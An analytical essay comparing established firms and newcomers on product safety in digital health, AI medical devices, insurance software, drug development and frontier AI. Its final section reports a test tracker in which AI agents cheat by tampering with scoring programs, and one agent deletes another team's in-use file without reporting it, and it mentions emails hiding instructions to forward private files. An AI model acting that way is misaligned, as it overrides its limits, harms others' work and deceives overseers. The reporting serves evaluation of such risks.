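Day, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, scored 224 American start-ups that sold products to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. The companies were 7.7 years old on average and had raised $8.2 billion of venture capital in total. Each company's score was the number of clinical trials it had registered plus the number of its FDA filings. The median score was one. Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored zero, and 45 (20%) scored five or more. Of the companies that scored zero, 32 advertised a measured clinical benefit on their websites.

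Funding accounted for 8% of the variation in companies' scores, and age for 18%. Day and colleagues report no correlation with either, which is slightly too strong, because among 224 companies, links of that size are unlikely to be chance unless a few extreme companies produced them. Age probably matters because older companies have had more time to run trials. Still, a hospital could infer very little from a start-up's funding about how well it had tested its product.

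The score is a crude measure that gives a trial that found a product useless the same weight as one that found it effective. In a published reply, *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*, Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023) object that it also leaves out accreditation, validation by outside experts and peer-reviewed studies that don't appear in the trial registry. They work for Included Health, a digital health company, and cite its own randomised trial, which found that antibiotic prescribing fell. The objection is fair for firms whose services the FDA doesn't review, since they have no filings to count. But such firms can still register a trial, and accreditation is evidence of an organisation's procedures more than of whether its software works. The 44% figure probably overstates the share of these start-ups that had no good evidence, though it is hard to say by how much.

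Day and colleagues looked only at start-ups, which is a bigger limitation for comparing types of firm, because incumbents may have tested just as little. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025, whoever made them. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Few companies of any kind seem to run trials when they can reach the market without them.

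### Recalls by listed and private companies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

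Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled units. They had about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies. Because some devices were recalled many times, Lee and colleagues also estimated the odds that a device was ever recalled, adjusting for its validation, year of clearance and medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 14.6. If 2% of private companies' devices were recalled, that would mean about 11% of similar devices from public companies were. Devices without clinical validation also had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it.

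The study also found that the share of recalled devices lacking clinical validation was 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones. MedTech Dive took this to mean that public companies validate fewer of their devices, but the percentages cover only recalled devices. They also appear to be shares of recalls, so a device recalled five times counts five times. Private companies had only about 15 recalls, so their 40% is about six recalls, perhaps from two or three devices.

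Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors for faster launches may be to blame for these results. The results are weaker evidence against incumbents than they seem, because a public company is not necessarily an established one. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, has been in business since 1979 and is still private, while a young start-up can be public. The smaller public companies, which had the highest share of unvalidated recalls, may include many newcomers.

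Recalls also rise with use. Suppose two devices have the same fault, and each hospital that uses one has a 1% chance per year of noticing and reporting it. A device in 500 hospitals would have a 99% chance of at least one report within a year, compared with 18% for a device in 20 hospitals. Public companies probably sell more of each device than private companies do, so they would have more recalls even if both were equally careful. Researchers can't easily correct for this. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* that little is known about how often hospitals use these devices after the FDA authorises them.

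The number of recalls doesn't measure injuries either. Some recalls fix a fault before it hurts anyone, and a company that investigates complaints promptly will have more recalls than one that ignores them. A company with few recalls could have a good product, few customers or poor monitoring.

### What a later study adds

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them. The paper didn't analyse the type of company, but one of its results may help explain the public companies' record.

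| Kind of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software on its own | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with a physical device | 239 | 12.1% |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 7.2% |

Companies recalled devices with a physical part almost six times as often as software alone. A scanner can overheat or break as well as misread an image. Large public companies such as GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers sell scanners with AI built in, while many start-ups sell only software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If 45% of public companies' devices and 5% of private companies' devices had a physical part, that would roughly match the overall total. On the recall rates in the table, public companies would then recall 6.6% of their devices and private ones 2.6%, about two and a half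 times the rate, even if they were equally careful. Hardware could therefore explain a good part of the difference Lee and colleagues found, but probably not all of it.

Newcomers and incumbents also work in different specialties. Lee and Youn sorted device makers into incumbents, start-ups and technology companies, and found that the odds of a device being outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups as for incumbents. Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, but sorting firms as Lee and Youn did and counting recalls per use would be a much better test than comparing listed and private companies.

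Both recall studies found fewer recalls among devices with clinical studies, but the later one suggests a smaller effect. In the raw figures, companies recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. After Ren and colleagues accounted for other features, a typical device's estimated chance of being recalled within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no difference. Testing before launch probably prevents some recalls, but companies may also be more likely to test products that rarely go wrong.

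Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective evaluation, or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would be easier for a start-up than a trial before launch, because it could earn money while collecting the evidence. They would also cover incumbents' older products, which a rule for new devices would miss.

### Epic's sepsis model

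Many hospital tools never went through FDA review. In 2018, Epic released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it. Epic was an incumbent in patient records and was adding a feature for existing customers. The hospitals that deployed the model were mostly incumbents too.

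In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used a standard measure, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. They found 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.77 and 0.83, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*.

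In practice, the model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It caught a third of the cases, while random alerts for the same number of patients would have caught 18%. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model could have helped them. But staff would have had to deal with alerts for 6,971 patients to find them, and people who receive that many false alarms tend to stop paying attention.

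Part of the problem was that Epic trained the model to predict sepsis using a definition that relied on the treatment patients received. The model also used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well in Epic's tests by identifying patients whom doctors had already spotted.

Epic said it began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022)). The new version uses an international definition of sepsis and a more flexible kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across about 227,000 patient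 visits at four health systems.

| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis, at a setting that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within the next 12 hours. The evaluation also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the model had the blood test result it needs. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

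More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, three years after Epic replaced it. This weakens the case for incumbents. Hospitals could have tested the model on years of their own patient records before switching it on, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. Many may have trusted a supplier they had long known.

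A newcomer has since gone through the review that Epic's first model did not. In 2026 Bayesian Health, a start-up with origins at Johns Hopkins University, received FDA clearance for a sepsis tool, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. The FDA had clarified in 2022 that it regards software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* describes encouraging results for an algorithm from Johns Hopkins. But the 20% figure compares patients whose alerts staff confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts they did not confirm quickly, so it may partly reflect how busy the staff were. The case shows that a newcomer can go through more scrutiny than an incumbent did, but neither a start-up's clearance nor a good result from one hospital group proves that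 newcomers build safer sepsis tools.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Insurers' software can harm patients by helping to decide who pays for their treatment. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, is now a UnitedHealth subsidiary. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that the program compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

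The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the program override doctors' judgement. Potter also cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that is right, the staff formally in charge had a strong reason to agree with the software.

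UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) to hand over documents about how it developed and used the program, what incentives it gave care coordinators, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the program. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and data.

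The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the best evidence so far that something changed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the program from that of the new managers and targets that came with it, and a strict insurer could have cut stays using only a spreadsheet.

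The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs base it on the roughly 90% of appeals that succeeded, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would recheck the other 99,800 decisions. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. High reversal rates are also common among the private insurers in Medicare, the federal programme for older people. Potter reports that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of these insurers' denials and won more than 80% of the time. A low appeal rate is still worrying, because an insurer saves money on every wrong denial that a patient doesn't contest.

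The court is still far from deciding who is right. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of other customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). That is four years after the lawsuit began and more than eight years after UnitedHealth started using the program. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

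The franchise value argument, that incumbents take more care because they have more to lose, is weak here. UnitedHealth has an enormous business to protect, but if a patient goes home too early and falls a month later, people are unlikely to count it as an AI accident. An incumbent's fear for its reputation can prevent only the harms that people are likely to notice and trace back to it. A new insurer would not necessarily behave better, since it would also save money from wrong denials.

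### Woebot leaves and Doctronic starts

Woebot Health, a start-up founded in 2017, offered a chatbot that taught people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. About 1.5 million people used it. Staff wrote its replies in advance, so it could not improvise dangerous advice. In a small randomised trial, students who used it for two weeks had fewer symptoms of depression than students who received an e-book. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency had not worked out how to regulate the large language models Woebot wanted to use.

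The founder's explanation is plausible, although a founder has an obvious reason to blame the regulator and a scripted chatbot would have struggled against ChatGPT anyway. It suggests that the rules can remove a careful newcomer while leaving riskier products alone. Companion apps such as Character.AI were sold as entertainment and needed no clearance, although some of their users were also lonely or depressed. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues more generally that the cost of complying with health AI rules is creating barriers to entry. If so, a good safety record among the remaining newcomers could be partly a selection effect, because they are the ones that could afford the review or found a way to avoid it.

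Utah is trying a different approach with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions. The state runs a programme that can temporarily relax its rules for a company that accepts conditions and shares data. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, patients with long-term conditions can pay $4 to have the AI renew any of about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. The list excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can act alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI, which gives patients some protection if the company cannot pay for a mistake.

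Doctronic's main supporting result came from before the trial began. The company told the state that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI might have been right in any of the four cases where they disagreed. But urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, where the danger is often something that has changed since the last prescription, such as the patient's kidney function or another drug they now take.

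The check on the first 250 renewals is a sensible safeguard against common mistakes but a weak one against rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Utah could get a much better estimate if doctors kept checking a random sample and compared the AI's errors with those doctors make when renewing the same medicines. It should also count patients who would otherwise have run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment. Most of these conditions could apply to incumbents too. If staff at each hospital had checked the first few hundred alerts from Epic's sepsis model, many hospitals would have found out within weeks that most of the alerts were false.

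## Drug developers who must pass the same review

A new drug has to pass the same federal review whether it comes from a one-product start-up or a century-old company, so unequal rules are unlikely to explain any differences in how newcomers and incumbents behave. Young drug companies seem slower to give up on weak drugs, and experienced ones get through the review more easily. Researchers have barely studied whether either group's drugs are safer once doctors prescribe them.

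Pre-market review is a regulator's examination of a product before a company may sell it. Under a 1906 law, the American government could seize a harmful medicine only after it had gone on sale. In 1937 an antibacterial syrup made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before selling a drug, as the National Academies recount. Since 1962 manufacturers have also had to show that a drug works.

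Drug developers test new drugs in three phases of human trials. Phase I usually tests safety in fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests both safety and benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. The company then applies to the FDA for approval. The trials can take nine years and the review more than a year, according to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). This process is far more demanding than the 510(k) route that most AI medical devices take.

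### Why young firms continue weak trials

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They classed a company as young if its yearly revenue was $30 million or less. These companies typically had no products on the market and one or two drugs in development. Guedj and Scharfstein also split the young companies by whether they held more than $30 million in cash.

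| | Mature firms | Young firms with little cash | Young firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

Young firms as a whole took 61% of their drugs into Phase II, compared with 45% for mature firms, but their drugs did worse in those trials. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in young firms' Phase II trials and 12% in mature firms' trials.

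Guedj and Scharfstein blame the position of the managers. At a large company, senior managers choose among many drugs and lose little personally when they drop one. At a firm with a single drug, stopping may mean closing the company or starting again in a field where the managers know less. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the firm could get for the drug by stopping now. A manager who cares only about the firm's value continues if

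pX − I ≥ A

A manager who also gains a private benefit, b, from keeping the project alive continues if

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $24 million and the firm could sell the drug for $1 million today. The first manager needs a 25% chance of success. If keeping the project is worth $10 million to the second manager, a 15% chance is enough. The large company would therefore drop a drug with a 20% chance, while the small one would continue developing it. Over-optimism would have the same effect as a private benefit, and the two look the same in the data.

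Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for each drug's novelty and market size, in case young firms had continued because their drugs could earn more, but this made almost no difference. The few drugs that young firms launched also sold less in their first three years than those of mature firms.

Reluctance to stop is probably not the whole explanation, though. If young firms had started with equally good drugs and stopped fewer of them, at least as large a share should have reached Phase III as at mature firms. Within the study's time limits, only 8% of young firms' Phase I drugs reached it, compared with 16% for mature firms. That gap alone could be due to chance, but the FDA eventually approved 6% of young firms' drugs and 15% of mature firms'. Young firms' drugs may have been worse from the start, or the firms may have been less skilled at running trials, as an earlier study by Danzon and colleagues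 had suggested.

The result for cash also complicates the case for incumbents, which holds that start-ups running out of money are the most tempted to gamble. In this study, the young firms with more money were the least selective. Firms with little cash had to persuade outsiders to pay for Phase II, and outsiders would be reluctant to fund a drug with poor prospects. The study excluded private companies, so it doesn't show whether venture capitalists, who like large gambles, would have stopped these trials earlier or later.

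A weak trial can harm patients, who risk side effects for little chance of benefit and may miss a better treatment. But Guedj and Scharfstein measured tumours and decisions, not injuries, so their study is evidence about willingness to take risks more than about safety. Most of the weak drugs never reached the public because they failed in later trials. In a market with no such review, a manager just as reluctant to stop could release the product directly to customers.

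### Experience with the FDA

Large companies have long received faster drug approvals than small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 onwards. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15% of those from small ones.

The researchers attribute 30–55% of this advantage to familiarity. An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug can't undo the damage to the agency's reputation, so it makes sense to wait for more information when a company is unknown. A company with about six more past submissions than another could expect approval about three months sooner. Lobbying and other signs of political influence did not consistently explain the advantage. Earlier studies had mostly left out drugs that the FDA had not approved,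 and so understated the newcomers' difficulty. When the researchers included these drugs, the estimated effect of company size more than doubled.

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) found that the FDA approves the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. The term "early entrant" could easily mislead readers looking for evidence about newcomers, because it refers to an early drug, which may come from a company of any age. Among 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006, the pattern depended much more on the disease than on the firm. The likely cause is pressure from patients, which eases once a drug is available. The finding gives little support to the suspicion that incumbents have captured the regulator.

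The best direct comparison of first-time and experienced drug developers is nearly twenty years old. The FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen to find out why many applications need more than one round of review. Booz Allen's *PDUFA Initiatives and Evaluations* covers 185 applications from fiscal years 2002–07. In the first round, the FDA approved 55% of applications from companies with an earlier approval and 38% of those from companies without one. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

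Inexperienced companies seem to have made avoidable mistakes. Of these companies, 52% had no meeting with the FDA to discuss Phase II results and plan the next steps, compared with 28% of experienced ones. FDA reviewers quoted in Booz Allen Hamilton's *Independent Evaluation of FDA's First Cycle Review Performance* (2006) thought newcomers often submitted poor applications because they didn't know the rules. Some of the faults that delayed applications had little to do with patient safety, such as documents not translated into English. Others were serious, such as a failure to rule out that a drug promoted tumours.

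More recent figures compare companies by size instead. Pink Sheet's *Big Pharma Companies Have Higher US FDA Approval Percentage Than Everybody Else* reports that since 2021 the FDA has approved almost 80% of new drugs from the biggest companies and 60% of those from the rest. But "the rest" includes medium-sized companies that have been through the process many times.

The European figures have similar problems. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 40% of small companies' applications received a favourable opinion, compared with 93% of larger companies' applications, but only 11 applications came from small companies. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* covers many more drugs, all approved in the United States for rare diseases. The odds of European authorisation were less than a third as high for small companies' drugs as for large companies' drugs,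 but some of the small companies may never have applied in Europe.

The gap between first-time and experienced sponsors may have narrowed since 2007. In 2012 the FDA began holding more discussions with every applicant during the review, which should have helped newcomers most if they mostly failed because they did not know what reviewers wanted. ERG's *PDUFA V Program Assessment* (2016) found that first-round approvals then became more common, especially for applications with problems the sponsor could fix. For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA's preliminary first-round approval rates are 76% for priority reviews and 68% for standard ones, compared with about half of all applications in the Booz Allen study.

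First-time sponsors are no longer unusual. They received about 40% of approvals in the years before 2019, according to *Are Regulation and Innovation Priorities Serving Public Health Needs?*. The FDA counts a company as an "emerging sponsor" if it has never held an approval, even if its parent or partner has several. So some of these newcomers can draw on an incumbent's experience, as Cruise could have drawn on General Motors'.

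### Faster approval and safer drugs

Incumbents' higher approval rate is imperfect evidence that their drugs are safer, because part of their advantage comes from being known to the FDA and knowing how to apply. Carpenter and colleagues argue that familiarity could speed up approval even for a company whose safety record is slightly below average. A better measure of safety is what happens after a drug goes on sale, when far more people take it than took part in the trials.

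Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings...*, examined 219 new drugs that reached the American market before the end of 2009. By July 2016, companies had withdrawn 11 for safety reasons, and 30 had received a new boxed warning, the strongest warning the FDA puts on a label. A new boxed warning was 3.9 times as likely for drugs that already had one at approval, and 3.5 times as likely for drugs with a priority review. Neither the number of patients in the trials nor the timing of the review made a clear difference.

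That last result conflicts with other research. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were up to seven times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. They suspected that reviewers were rushing. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 drugs in which those approved near a deadline also had more safety problems. The studies cover different years and count different events, so it is still unclear how much haste matters.

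The predictors reported in these studies concern the drug, the disease and the review, not the sponsor's size or experience. The same is true of *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, in which 36 of 52 cancer drugs later needed some safety action, usually a new warning. There is therefore no good evidence on whether experienced companies' approved drugs are safer than newcomers'.

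Researchers could compare first-time sponsors with experienced ones, since the FDA already records which sponsors are new, but they would need a large sample. Suppose 40% of the 219 drugs had come from first-time sponsors, and 41 drugs had run into serious trouble. A study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was as large as 28% of drugs from first-time sponsors running into trouble, compared with 13% of the rest. Researchers would also have to adjust for how many people used each drug, as with recalls of medical devices.

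### Merck and Vioxx

Merck's handling of Vioxx, a painkiller that was later withdrawn, shows how badly an experienced incumbent can behave after passing the review. Merck had been in the American drug business for more than a century when the FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review. In November 2000 Merck's researchers published a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, half of whom took Vioxx and half naproxen, an older painkiller. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, but the published article left out three of the twenty.

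Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting patients' hearts rather than Vioxx damaging them. That would explain the whole difference only if naproxen prevented four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. Merck continued to promote Vioxx, and the FDA did not add information about the heart risk to the label until April 2002. A second trial then compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had had growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were nearly twice as common on Vioxx (46 against 26), and Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

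Merck had something to lose from a safety failure. Its shares fell by about a quarter on the day it withdrew Vioxx, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. But Vioxx was earning about $2.5 billion a year, so admitting the problem early would also have been very expensive. When a drug makes up much of a company's franchise value, protecting that value can give the company a reason to explain away bad news. A start-up with one product would face the same temptation, though it would probably have sold to fewer people and could not have paid such a settlement.

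Going through an approval process mostly teaches a company how to get products approved, and this case shows that a company can know the regulator well, pass the full review and still respond badly to evidence of harm. One case can't show that incumbents are more dangerous than newcomers.

### Drugs discovered with AI

The newest entrants use AI to choose which molecules to test, or to design new ones. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues reported that 75 such drugs had entered human trials since 2015, based on a count across more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase I results had succeeded. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the usual rates as 40–65% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. That review is from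 September 2026 but still relies on the same count, which covers trials up to 2023.

The Phase I result looks impressive even for a small sample, since the true rate is probably at least 70%. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes such results to AI being good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is most of what Phase I tests, and adds that Phase II depends on whether the company has understood the disease. Another possible explanation is that these companies mostly chose familiar biological targets, where surprises are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also warns that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many results come from their own announcements.

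In the cancer-drug study, young firms moved more drugs past Phase I without having better ones. If "success" partly reflects a company's decision to continue, the same reluctance to stop could inflate the AI companies' figure. Their drugs should then do worse than average in Phase II. They haven't so far, but the sample is only ten drugs, so the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

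The best-known example is rentosertib, the AI drug company Insilico Medicine's treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In an early Phase II trial of 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, the drug was well tolerated and its benefit grew with the dose, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. A trial that small can't rule out uncommon side effects. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be about an even chance of no cases among 71 people, even if all of them had taken it. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review from June 2026, still describes rentosertib as a Phase II drug.

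The review also lists several failures. Recursion reported limited benefit from one of its drugs, Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that it would not work well, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Exscientia acted as a careful firm should. Having other drugs to work on presumably made stopping easier.

Many young drug companies share the later work with incumbents. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5% of young firms' drugs were already part of an alliance in Phase I, often with a large company that paid towards the trials in return for the right to sell the drug. An established company may therefore be selling the drug by the time any rare side effects appear. But an incumbent's funding does not necessarily make a young firm as cautious as the incumbent. The alliances did not make young firms noticeably more selective, since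 their partnered drugs moved into Phase II about as often as their other drugs. There is no comparable count of alliances for AI companies.

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on using AI to produce evidence for a drug application. Its recommendations, like those in most FDA guidance, aren't binding. It advises sponsors to state what question the model helps to answer and how much the decision depends on it, then to test the model more thoroughly where a mistake could do more harm. One of the FDA's examples is a model that predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. A wrong prediction could kill someone, so the sponsor would need strong evidence that the model works. The guidance doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so a start-up that finds a molecule with AI must prove the drug in the same three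 phases of trials as an incumbent that finds one in a laboratory.

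## The companies that build the most capable AI

Companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves how much to test before a release, and they have more freedom in this than drug companies do. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were established technology firms long before chatbots became popular. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began as AI companies and are newcomers to those firms' markets.

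The distinction between incumbents and newcomers is rough. Google was an incumbent in search but followed OpenAI into chatbots. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI; Google and Amazon have invested billions in Anthropic; and xAI has merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Because all three newcomers have had rich backers, comparing them with the older firms shows little about start-ups that are short of money.

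### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Seven outside experts judged them on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Kind of firm | Score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Newcomer | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
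| OpenAI | Newcomer | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Established | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Established | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Newcomer | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Established | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | Newcomer | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Newcomer | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Newcomer | 0.33 | F | F |

Newcomers have both the best and the worst scores. Established firms average 1.40 and newcomers 1.21, but among American companies the newcomers lead, 1.86 to 1.67. Both gaps are much smaller than the two points that separate Anthropic from xAI. Whether a company is an incumbent or a newcomer seems to predict very little here. The founders' aims may matter more, since some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

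The index omits Microsoft and Amazon, so it covers only half of the established American firms. It also measures practices more than harm. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much a company discloses, and a careful but secretive company would score badly on those.

The companies' record on publishing safety frameworks is similarly mixed. A framework typically names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and respond. Two newcomers published first, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI that December. The incumbents followed, with Google DeepMind publishing in May 2024 and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft by February 2025. Another newcomer, xAI, had only a draft by then and was the last to finish, in August, after missing its own May deadline.

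A company that publishes a safety pledge early may not keep it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near certain danger levels. The first two are newcomers and the other two are established firms. Competition is a more likely cause than market position, because a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to get ahead.

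### How often their agents cheat

Tests of the models themselves are a useful check on grades for paperwork. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

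| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon are nearly 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones, and this one belongs to an earlier generation, so training methods may have improved since then, or Google may have put less effort into the cheaper model. A hospital that chose a model because it trusted Google could end up with either rate.

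The small differences near the top deserve less attention. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, such as an email that tells it to forward private files. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to developers, but it pays for the public tests itself.

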